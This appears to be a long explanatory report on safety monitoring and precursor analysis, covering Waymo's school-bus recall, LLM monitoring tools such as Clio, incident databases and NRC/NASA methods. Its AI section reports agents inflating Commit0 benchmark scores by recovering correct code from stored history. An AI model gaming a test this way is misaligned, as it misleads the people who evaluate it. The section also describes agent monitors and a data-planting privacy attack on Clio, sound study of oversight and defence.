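Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, released new software on 20 August 2025 and had deployed it widely by mid-September. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what followed. Waymo's cars already had a feature to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be getting on or off.

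Waymo's own monitoring caught an event on 22 September that the company later identified as the first with this cause. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed stopped buses and found the fault. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a fix outside the usual schedule, and Waymo installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. This is roughly how an indicator should work, and the fix was complete eight weeks after the first event.

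The regulator, by contrast, learned of the problem through a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October because of that report, when it had no complaints or manufacturer reports about the problem on file. It reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which needed no further work because they already had the new software.

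Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses illegally. The Austin school district has cameras on all its buses and sends citations to the owners of vehicles that do this. On 20 November, its lawyers complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had reported an update in a letter. Those five are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. The later violations are stronger evidence. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation on 1 December. By mid-January, the district's count was 24, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest four to three days in December and one in January.

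Waymo had also tried to test the problem directly. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* describes a four-hour session in early December, for which the district provided seven buses of different makes and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session.

One likely explanation is that the fix addressed only one of the hazard's several causes. In its recall report, Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so Waymo had not linked at least eight citations to the fault.

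The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal accident investigator, describes an event with an apparently different cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, ahead of any other vehicle. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

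On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete. This does not show that the cars got worse, because the period after the fix was probably longer and may have included more driving. Determining whether they did requires the number of incidents and bus encounters in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that the agency marked its totals as confidential.

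So the first fix did not stop the cars from passing buses, although it may have removed the particular fault that Waymo described. Waymo says that it has since made significant improvements and that it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but part of that period was the summer holiday, and citations depend on a camera or a police officer seeing the car.

Throughout the dispute, Waymo defended itself with general performance metrics. It told CBS News that its cars had five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Both figures could be correct and still not address the school district's complaint, because they count injury crashes and none of the reported passes led to a collision. It is also unclear how Waymo compares with human drivers around school buses. Austin has cited vehicles more than 7,000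 times for passing its buses, so Waymo's share is tiny, but Waymo also has far fewer cars on the road. The district police noted that about 98 percent of cited drivers did not receive a second citation. That standard is harsh for a fleet, which drives far more than one person does, but Waymo's cars share their software, so a correction for one should reach them all.

Waymo refused the district's request to keep its cars off the roads when children were boarding or leaving buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its fixes were sufficient. But a year later, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and California had barred them from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the United States while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars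 over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Objections to relying on indicators

An indicator can only test a claim that someone wrote down, and it may miss violations because the claim can be false while the indicator stays within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, also concede that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim. They propose additional indicators to monitor the others. One raises an alarm when an accident happens without warning from any lower-level indicator. Another raises an alarm when a threshold is crossed again after a fix, as probably would have happened in Austin with a threshold on vehicles passing buses. These checks help a company learn from a surprise but can't prevent the first one. Finding failures outside any written claim takes other methods, which the next section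 describes.

Companies can also choose thresholds that they are sure to meet. UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of risk according to the safety case, which the company writes. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this gives the company a good deal of latitude.

In the school bus example, suppose the company reviews its claim whenever it counts 10 failures in 50,000 encounters. If the true failure rate were double the claimed one, the count would reach 10 a little over half the time. With a limit of 20, the count would trigger a review less than 1 percent of the time, and the 12 failures would not have triggered one. The definition of an encounter matters just as much, because a company that counts every parked school bus its cars pass can make its failure rate look much lower without changing how they drive.

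Fixing the thresholds and definitions before release helps, but outsiders also need enough data to check them. Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Benefit*, argue that companies testing on public roads should have to share safety data, including near-crash data, because the public bears the risk of the tests. Companies treat much of this data as a competitive asset, but a regulator could publish counts of incidents and encounters without revealing how the software works.

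The most severe events are usually too rare to test a claim. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million driverless miles. At those rates, the probability of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5 and 39 percent, so Cruise could have learned very little from having none.

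Leading indicators provide more data, but someone has to show that they predict severe events. UL 4600 does this by comparing them with lagging results, which is difficult when there are hardly any deaths or serious injuries. Events that fall between leading indicators and severe harm may be the most useful. Cars passed stopped school buses often enough for Waymo's engineers to notice a rising rate within weeks, and each pass broke a rule meant to protect children.

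## Recognising failures nobody foresaw in machine-learning and language-model systems

Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault because the company was already measuring how often its cars passed stopped buses. Language-model developers often have no such measurement for a failure because nobody has foreseen the failure.

In a hypothetical case, a company offers a general-purpose assistant built on a language model, and people caring for relatives start using it to translate hospital discharge leaflets. In one language the assistant sometimes drops the word "not", so a warning against taking a drug with ibuprofen becomes an instruction to take them together. The service keeps running and the translation reads well. The carer can't read the original and thanks the assistant. The patient falls ill four days later, and the doctor who treats him has never heard of the assistant. The company's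 monitors check for listed categories such as threats and malware, which don't include mistranslated leaflets.

Ordinary software tests can miss such failures too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes silent failures in one working system that runs language-model agents. The system passed its 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks during most of the incidents, and the best way to detect the failures was to have a person use the product as a customer would. The team now sets aside half an hour a week for this, during which nobody may write code. The paper covers failures that the tests missed, so the tests were bound to look bad, but it is still useful to know what caught these failures.

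Developers could also foresee more failures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature and find that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. But longer lists and more testing won't catch every failure. Anthropic concedes that its audits of Claude models before release gave no warning of severe misbehaviour that came to light later.

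### Classifiers and base rates

A provider can run a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, on every input and output. It can work fast enough to block a reply before the user reads it. But it detects only the categories its developers defined, and the proportion of its alarms that are correct depends on how common the harm is.

Suppose, using invented figures, that users hold 10 million conversations in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A classifier flags 95 percent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9 percent of harmless ones unflagged (its specificity). It then flags 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones (0.1 percent of 9,999,900), so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations are harmful.

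This is a good classifier, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. If 10,000 conversations had been harmful instead of 100, about half of its flags would have been correct.

The usual remedy is to have people, or a slower and more expensive model, review the flagged conversations a second time and more carefully. Suppose this review recognises 90 percent of the harmful conversations and clears 99 percent of the harmless ones.

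| Stage (invented figures) | Harmful | Harmless | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Kept after second review | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The company now has fewer than 200 conversations to investigate, but it misses nine more harmful ones. The calculation assumes that the second reviewer doesn't repeat the classifier's mistakes. If both are language models with similar training, they may well misjudge the same text, and the second stage would then clear far fewer false alarms than the table shows.

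If reviewers read 500 flagged conversations chosen at random, they should find about five real cases, which is enough to estimate roughly how many there are among all the flagged conversations. They should also read some conversations that the classifier did not flag, since failures without a category end up there. Random sampling works well for common failures. If 1 in 1,000 conversations contained a reversed translation, a random sample of 10,000 would include about ten. But if only 1 in 100,000 did, the sample would contain none about 90 percent of the time. Reviewers also have to recognise the failure, which for a reversed translation takes someone who knows both languages.

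### Reviewing what agents do

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running code or operating a computer. A sequence of its actions can do damage even if each action is harmless on its own. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic reviews agents' work. A model summarises each interaction, and a model then summarises those summaries, so that a reviewer can spot a pattern spread over many sessions. They call this early research. A summary can leave out an odd detail that matters, particularly if nothing indicated to the model that it was odd.

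Two approaches don't require anyone to name the failure in advance. The first learns what normal work looks like and raises an alarm at departures from it. The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) learn only from healthy runs, so nobody has to label failures for training. The test covered only four kinds of deliberately planted failure, all of which a program can verify, and unforeseen failures may be less obvious. This approach can also raise false alarms on unusual but harmless runs and miss harmful runs that look normal.

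The other approach compares groups of agent runs. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that highlights behaviour more common in one group than in others and passes it to a person for judgement. The researchers used it to find a previously unknown flaw in a programming benchmark called Commit0, though not in a system in public use. Agents could recover the correct code from the project's stored history, which inflated the scores of five models. Because the method relies on differences between groups, it will probably miss a fault that affects every group equally.

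Language models also review other models' output directly. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, a language model criticised the previous day's output and found real faults, including a fabrication. It also had two bugs of its own, one of which made it report a truncation that had not happened. The paper recommends testing a reviewing model like any other component, by planting faults for it to find.

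### Clustering conversations

Anthropic built Clio to find uses and risks that nobody thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. A second program turns the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones.
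3. Another model writes a title and a short description for each group.
4. The system arranges the groups into a hierarchy, which analysts can browse without reading any conversation.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, it sorted 94 percent into the right category, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

Clustering works best when a problem shows up across many conversations rather than in any one of them. Using Clio, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they belonged to a spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Its researchers also used Clio to find errors in existing classifiers, by having a model score conversations for concern and looking for clusters where its scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers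 had wrongly flagged CV help and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison treats the scoring model as correct, so it can't reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

There is less evidence that clustering finds wholly new hazards. Anthropic ran Clio after it first let Claude operate computers in October 2024, and again before the US elections that year. It says that the first exercise improved its safety measures, but names no new kind of harm. Most of the election activity it removed was campaigning that its policy already banned. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case and cannot follow what happens after the conversation or prove that a behaviour is absent. In the translation example, an analyst could learn that many people translate hospital leaflets, a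 use that may be missing from the hazard log, but would not learn that some translations are wrong unless one of the questions covered accuracy.

Clio's successor has made these limits clearer. According to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, each use it to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question led the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The samples also excluded business customers, so they would have missed a hospital that used Claude through a business account.

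Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small. A cluster's label tends to reflect its worst members, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters to measure how common a harm is. It recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories and using clusters to understand what those categories contain.

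### Users, outside researchers and drift tests

Users report problems that they notice and that bother them, so they are good at detecting refused requests and obvious mistakes. But the carer in the example would have given the faulty translation a good rating. People harmed by someone else's use of a system usually have no feedback button. A company can learn more from feedback if it also asks about the outcome later, or invites reports from people who are not its customers, such as ward nurses.

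Outside researchers can test cases the company did not think of, in languages and professions its staff don't know. Their reports usually include an example that engineers can try to reproduce. The reports show that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users encounter it, because a researcher may have spent a week provoking it.

A drift test compares recent data with a reference period and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. In the earlier example of software that reads head scans, a drift test on slice thickness would have raised an alarm in January, when the hospital changed its night settings, well before a patient deteriorated. It would not have needed radiologists' reports. But the alarm would only have shown that the scans had changed, and the maker would still have had to find out whether the software worked properly on them. With millions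 of records, almost any trivial change is statistically significant, so the maker has to decide how large a change deserves attention. A drift test also can't find a fault that has existed since release, because nothing has changed.

### Deciding whether odd cases form a new hazard

Suppose a nurse reports that the assistant reversed the meaning of a warning when translating it, and a search of the assistant's records finds 40 conversations that look similar. The analyst first writes a case definition, a rule for which conversations count: "a translated medical instruction that means the opposite of the original". Two bilingual reviewers apply it separately and agree that 31 of the conversations meet it. The other nine are clumsy translations. Unlike a cluster label, the definition also lets the analyst count the same kind of failure next month.

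She then compares the 31 cases with the hazard log. The nearest row covers the assistant recommending a wrong dose. Its controls are a refusal to suggest doses and a message to ask a pharmacist, and its safety requirement is that the assistant must never recommend a dose. She asks three things about that row:

- **Is the source of harm the same?** In the existing row, the assistant invents advice. Here it corrupts correct advice from a hospital, and the reader trusts it as the hospital's.
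- **Should the controls have acted?** They respond to requests for advice, and nobody asked for any.
- **Did the system break the safety requirement?** It recommended nothing, so it met the requirement in all 31 cases while patients were at risk.

These answers justify a new row. If the users had asked for a dose and received a wrong one, she would have recorded a failed control on the existing row. If the refusals had failed only in one language, she would have recorded that language as a new cause.

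Some cases will fall between these, and analysts can reasonably disagree about them. Adding a new row for every oddity scatters the evidence and makes each hazard look rarer than it is. Merging cases too readily is probably worse, because a row that already lists controls suggests that someone has dealt with the problem. The analyst should also search beyond the 31, since a model that drops "not" from a leaflet may do the same to a tenancy agreement or a machine manual. Finding out which part of the system drops the word is a separate investigation.

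### Incident databases and the missing denominator

Public databases collect reports of AI harm, largely from the news. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and a monitor run by the OECD. A hazard analyst can use them to learn what has gone wrong with other people's products, as a device engineer uses MAUDE.

Like MAUDE, AI incident databases can't supply rates. The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use the systems, how often use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets reported. If reports of a failure rise from 20 to 60 in a year, use may have tripled, the systems may have become three times as dangerous, or newspapers may have become three times as likely to report it. The reported share also varies between companies. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), databases that rely on media coverage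 miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, measured how misleading incident counts based on news reports can be. California requires companies that test driverless cars to report every collision and their annual mileage, which provides an official record for comparison. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database never listed more than four driverless-car incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). They also used each source to sort the months into six phases borrowed from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance.

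They conclude that experts should interpret the data, and show how by identifying the main turning points in Californian testing from news reports. This is a weak test because they already knew the history. They also assumed that developers rarely make their cars less safe, but Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars less safe around school buses.

No official record exists of deepfakes, which are faked images, video or audio of real people, so the researchers estimated exposure from the popularity of eight face-swapping and similar projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They adjusted for media interest using Google searches. By this measure, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, though the raw count surged only in 2023. The result held when the researchers changed the model's settings, but it may still be wrong, because popularity among programmers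 is only an indirect measure of how many fakes people make.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) classifies trends by their direction, without precise rates. The analyst states who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts and over what period. She then estimates the change in harm and in exposure from the best available evidence, or declines to classify the trend if that evidence is too poor. The trend is "Mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "Escalating" if both rise.

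The researchers' main case concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, three of which described safety tests. The researchers instead combined estimates of user numbers with figures published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 2.4 million and 4 million of them. Because exposure had tripled while harm had grown to 1.7 times its 2024 level, they classified the trend as Mitigating, with a probability of 58.6 percent. They put the probability that the evidence could not settle the matter at 31.6 percent.

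The result depends heavily on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure just gives back that assumed share. The share falls from 60 percent to about a third because OpenAI reported better results for its newer models. The researchers applied those results to every chatbot, including ones whose makers have published nothing. OpenAI also tested its models on challenging conversations, so the estimated totals are probably too high. Even if the downward trend is right, the estimated number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million.

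The method did not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues also state that the method, which tracks hazards somebody has already described, will not identify new ways of causing harm.

Other proposals are rougher. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is growing much faster than incidents. It treats the result only as an indication of direction, because it has three yearly data points and the usage index mostly covers consumers rather than the business agents the report is about.

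*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how much bias it would take to overturn a finding. In an invented example, one system has 40 reported incidents and another, used equally often, has 20. If the share of incidents reported could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent for each system, the first has between 80 and 400 real incidents and the second between 40 and 200. The first could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 times as dangerous as the second. A related measure, the E-value, applies to hidden differences between the systems, such as use in riskier settings. For an observed risk ratio R, it equals R + √(R(R − 1)). If R is 2, a hidden difference could explain the whole result only if it were associated with both the choice of system and the harm by a risk ratio of at least 3.4 each.

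Such calculations mostly show that the counts support few conclusions. The same work concludes that the most direct remedy is to obtain audit data, including near-miss logs, from the organisations that operate the systems.

### The privacy objection

Finding unforeseen failures means examining conversations that nobody has reason to suspect, and many of them are private. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* states that analysts see only aggregates, that employees have no access to raw conversations, and that Clio never analyses a specific individual. The system also drops clusters with too few accounts, and a model checks the cluster descriptions for private details.

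Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested these protections on their own copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who already knew a few facts about a person could sometimes make the published summaries reveal that person's illness by planting conversations in the data. This worked for up to 65 percent of targets, depending on the models running the copy, and the answers were almost always right. The attack became much harder with more data. With Claude models and 100,000 conversations, it worked for 2 percent of targets, which is still a serious breach for those people.

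Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack impractical, because the attacker would not know the sampling period in advance and the planted conversations would have to survive random selection and human review. It also commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not identify any user in two weeks. As Annamalai and colleagues point out, the audit did not test planted conversations. They also argue that opening the tool to outside researchers gives more people the knowledge and motive to try the attack. It is still unknown how many conversations an attacker would have to plant in the live system.

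A stronger safeguard is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one record barely changes the output. *Urania* (2025) applies it to summaries of chatbot use by publishing only keywords that many conversations share. This method is designed to leave out rare cases, which include most new hazards when they first appear.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to a few authorised people and does not act against an account based on a cluster alone. These rules are reasonable, but the company enforces them itself, and the Imperial audit examined only the data released to researchers.

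After testers in the same audit linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, Anthropic planned to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. The change will protect users better, but it will also make outside researchers less likely to see a cluster of 31 mistranslated leaflets.

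## Deciding which minor anomalies warn of a major accident

An analyst who has recognised a new kind of failure still has to decide how much it matters. Most anomalies lead to nothing, and a company does not have enough engineers to investigate each one as thoroughly as a fatal accident. Precursor analysis estimates how much more would have had to go wrong for the event to end in a major accident. It does not rely on the harm done, because a near miss by definition causes none.

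The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered the method. In 1978, reviewers of an early study of reactor accidents recommended that the agency use the study's methods to analyse potential precursors as they appeared. In 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and that summer the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme.

### How close an event came to core damage

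NRC analysts take the failures in an event as given and estimate the probability that the remaining barriers would have failed too. They call this the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power supply. In this invented example, the emergency generator fails to start 1 time in 10, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the reactor without electricity fails 1 time in 100. The core is damaged only if both fail, so the conditional probability of core damage is 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The rarity of such storms doesn't affect this figure, because this one has already happened. Even if the generator started perfectly, analysts still use its usual failure rate, since it could have failed that day.

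This multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. If 1 generator failure in 20 comes from flooding that also disables the pump, the probability of losing both rises to about 6 in 1,000. The plant's test records might not reveal this shared cause, because the generator can still fail 1 test in 10 and the pump 1 in 100 when staff test them on different days.

| Situation (invented) | Calculation | Probability of core damage |
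|---|---|---|
| Power lost, both barriers work | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Power lost, generator fails, pump works | 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| Power lost, 1 generator failure in 20 also disables the pump | 0.1 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) | about 6 in 1,000 |
| No power loss, but the pump is broken for three months | 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.1 | about 1 in 800 |

The last row is a degraded condition, in which a barrier is missing but has not been needed. A blanket with the wrong thermal fuse is another example. Here the analyst does need to know how often power fails (once in 20 years in the example) and how long the pump was broken. Such conditions can be serious. In a case reported in 1991 at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina, damaged valves and drain lines would have diverted much of the emergency cooling water away from the reactor, and they had been in that state for a whole refuelling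 cycle. No accident occurred, but the NRC put the added probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event or condition is a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor, which the agency reports to Congress, if it is at least 1 in 1,000. For events that begin with a disturbance such as a reactor shutdown, the precursor threshold is instead the probability that the plant's own risk model gives for a permanent loss of the normal means of removing heat, if that is higher. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and the reactor shut down. Analysts put the conditional probability at 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire did not count as a precursor.

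Reviewers dismiss most reports before any detailed calculation. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports from nuclear plant operators in 2024. Reviewers dismissed 141 of them using written criteria. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding about a failed generator for which there was no operator report. The criteria include a catch-all for any event that the reviewer's experience suggests could have led to core damage, so the screening can also admit kinds of events that nobody had listed.

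### Where the probabilities come from

The NRC's accident precursor programme depends partly on a law requiring operators to report safety failures. Few other industries had such a law when the programme began. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute", because the NRC has inspectors permanently at every plant and penalties are severe. By comparison, device makers' reports to the FDA are late and vague.

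Analysts model the plant with an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance and branches at each barrier depending on whether that barrier works. In the early years they estimated the failure probability at each branch by dividing the number of times the equipment had failed by the number of times it had been needed or tested. They reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors, and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 years of operating a reactor.

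How closely to model individual plants was a problem from the start. A model of one plant describes it well, but a single plant has had too few failures to estimate the probabilities. Modeling all plants together provides plenty of data but can miss a weakness in the plant being assessed. The NRC began with two generic designs, moved to classes of similar plants, and by 1994 had 75 separate models.

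Precursors also help correct the models. If the barriers in the invented plant were independent, staff would expect both to be out of action about once in 1,000 demands. Six such occasions would be strong evidence that they share a cause of failure. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) describes this check as one of the main benefits of collecting precursors, because observed events don't depend on the modeller's assumption of independence. NRC analysts also look for separate faults that overlapped in time. In one of their examples, a generator fails its monthly test, so it may have been unusable since its last successful test, and the opposite generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month.

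### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had eaten a cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the bottom of the cavity, only a stainless steel lining about 9.5 millimetres thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to carry that load. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water.

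The NRC later put the probability of core damage at Davis-Besse at 6 in 1,000, six times the threshold for a significant precursor. No later event had reached that threshold by July 2024. The figure covers both the cavity in the lid and weaknesses in the plant's protection against a leak. After a leak, the emergency pumps may have to draw spilled water from a sump in the building, but debris could have clogged the sump's screens, and the pumps themselves might have degraded.

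The analysts made this calculation only after workers had found the cavity. Earlier signs included boric acid and corrosion deposits on air coolers inside the reactor building, which staff had to clean nine times in 1999 after several years when they had needed no cleaning. The operator, FirstEnergy, thought the coolers themselves were rusting. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, FirstEnergy acknowledged that its staff had recognised each problem but not what the problems meant together. FirstEnergy was unsure whether the signs could have led anyone to the lid in time. An NRC director thought that finding the problem earlier would have prevented such severe damage.

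The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes this type of degradation as unforeseen. The failure to foresee it was a weakness in the method as well as the plant, because any risk model that doesn't connect a dirty air cooler to the reactor vessel head will give the cooler a low rating. Precursor analysis can rank anomalies only along accident paths that someone has thought of.

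### Challenger and Columbia

The US Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* contrasts Davis-Besse with the two Space Shuttle disasters, whose precursors were much more obviously related to the accidents. Engineers had already seen failures in the same Shuttle components that later caused the crews' deaths.

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven people, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Engineers had found that hot gas had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In 1982 NASA had changed its safety records to classify the joint as lacking a dependable backup seal, but it then waived its own requirement for a backup so that flights could continue.

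The Space Shuttle Columbia was destroyed on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth with seven people on board. During launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the external fuel tank and broke open the edge of the left wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry. Foam had struck Shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design requirements forbade it, and engineers had come to treat the damage mostly as something to repair between flights.

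NASA (2011) accepts in its handbook on precursor analysis the finding of both official inquiries that its processes had not revealed what these anomalies meant for risk. It also quotes its safety advisory panel's complaint that "no process addresses the need to update a hazard analysis when anomalies occur."

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the engineers and managers responsible for the shuttle's boosters repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged that the risk had grown, studied the evidence, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and launched. Each safe return became evidence for the next decision, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. She called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, and people mostly followed the rules.

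Their reasoning was statistically weak. Challenger's last flight was the 25th of the Shuttle programme. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38 percent. Officials had also claimed a safety factor of three because the worst erosion had reached only a third of the O-ring's radius. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

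Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better than the night before it. That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against flying in such cold weather, and their managers reversed the recommendation after NASA officials challenged it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval. His memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) gives much more weight than Vaughan does to pressure from above. Vaughan argues that the engineers lost that night because they couldn't support their worry with the kind of data the organisation had taught everyone to demand. Her explanation calls for a rule about what counts as evidence, and McDonald's calls for someone outside the project with the power to stop a launch, though NASA probably needed both.

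There is also a danger of seeing normalisation of deviance everywhere after an accident. Every large organisation tolerates some departures from its specifications, and most of these departures never hurt anyone. In *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), the nuclear safety consultant Corcoran jokes about the "great retrovisual acuity" with which everyone identifies the precursors of past disasters. A useful method has to identify precursors before the accident.

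### NASA's procedure

After Columbia, NASA adapted the NRC's method. Spacecraft produce plenty of anomalies but few complete failures, so the agency relies more on expert judgement. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe three trial sessions between 2007 and 2009, in which engineers and risk analysts worked through more than 150 Shuttle anomalies. The procedure has five main steps:

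1. Collect the anomalies and screen out those with no bearing on safety.
2. Identify the physical mechanism behind each remaining one.
3. Ask whether the same mechanism could act in another place, at another time or more strongly.
4. Gather evidence and grade two likelihoods, that the mechanism would cause a serious failure and that this failure would lead to catastrophe.
5. Drop the anomaly, watch it for trends, or model its risk in detail.

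Engineers needed to apply the third step to the O-rings and the foam. Asking only whether a particular piece of foam did serious damage gives a reassuring answer, so an engineer also has to ask what a larger piece would do if it hit the wing's edge.

Screening depends on a few questions. The team can drop a failure if the system had enough working backups and the answer to each of these is no:

- Could the same cause disable the backups as well?
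- Could the failure spread to equipment upstream or downstream?
- Could it damage its surroundings, as leaking fuel would?

A faulty instrument can also be dropped from the list if it was used only for monitoring and nobody relied on it for real-time decisions, automatic control, warnings or managing the backups. Asking these questions should have kept the O-rings on the list, because cold stiffened both the primary ring and its backup in each joint.

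During the trials, the teams added two rules. They needed at least two types of evidence to grade something "unlikely", and they could not cite operating experience as proof that a failure would not happen, because that "would tend to normalize deviance". They could use past flights only to prove that a failure was possible. The second rule is stricter than statistics requires, since a thousand safe flights would be evidence of low risk, but no crewed spacecraft has flown nearly that many times.

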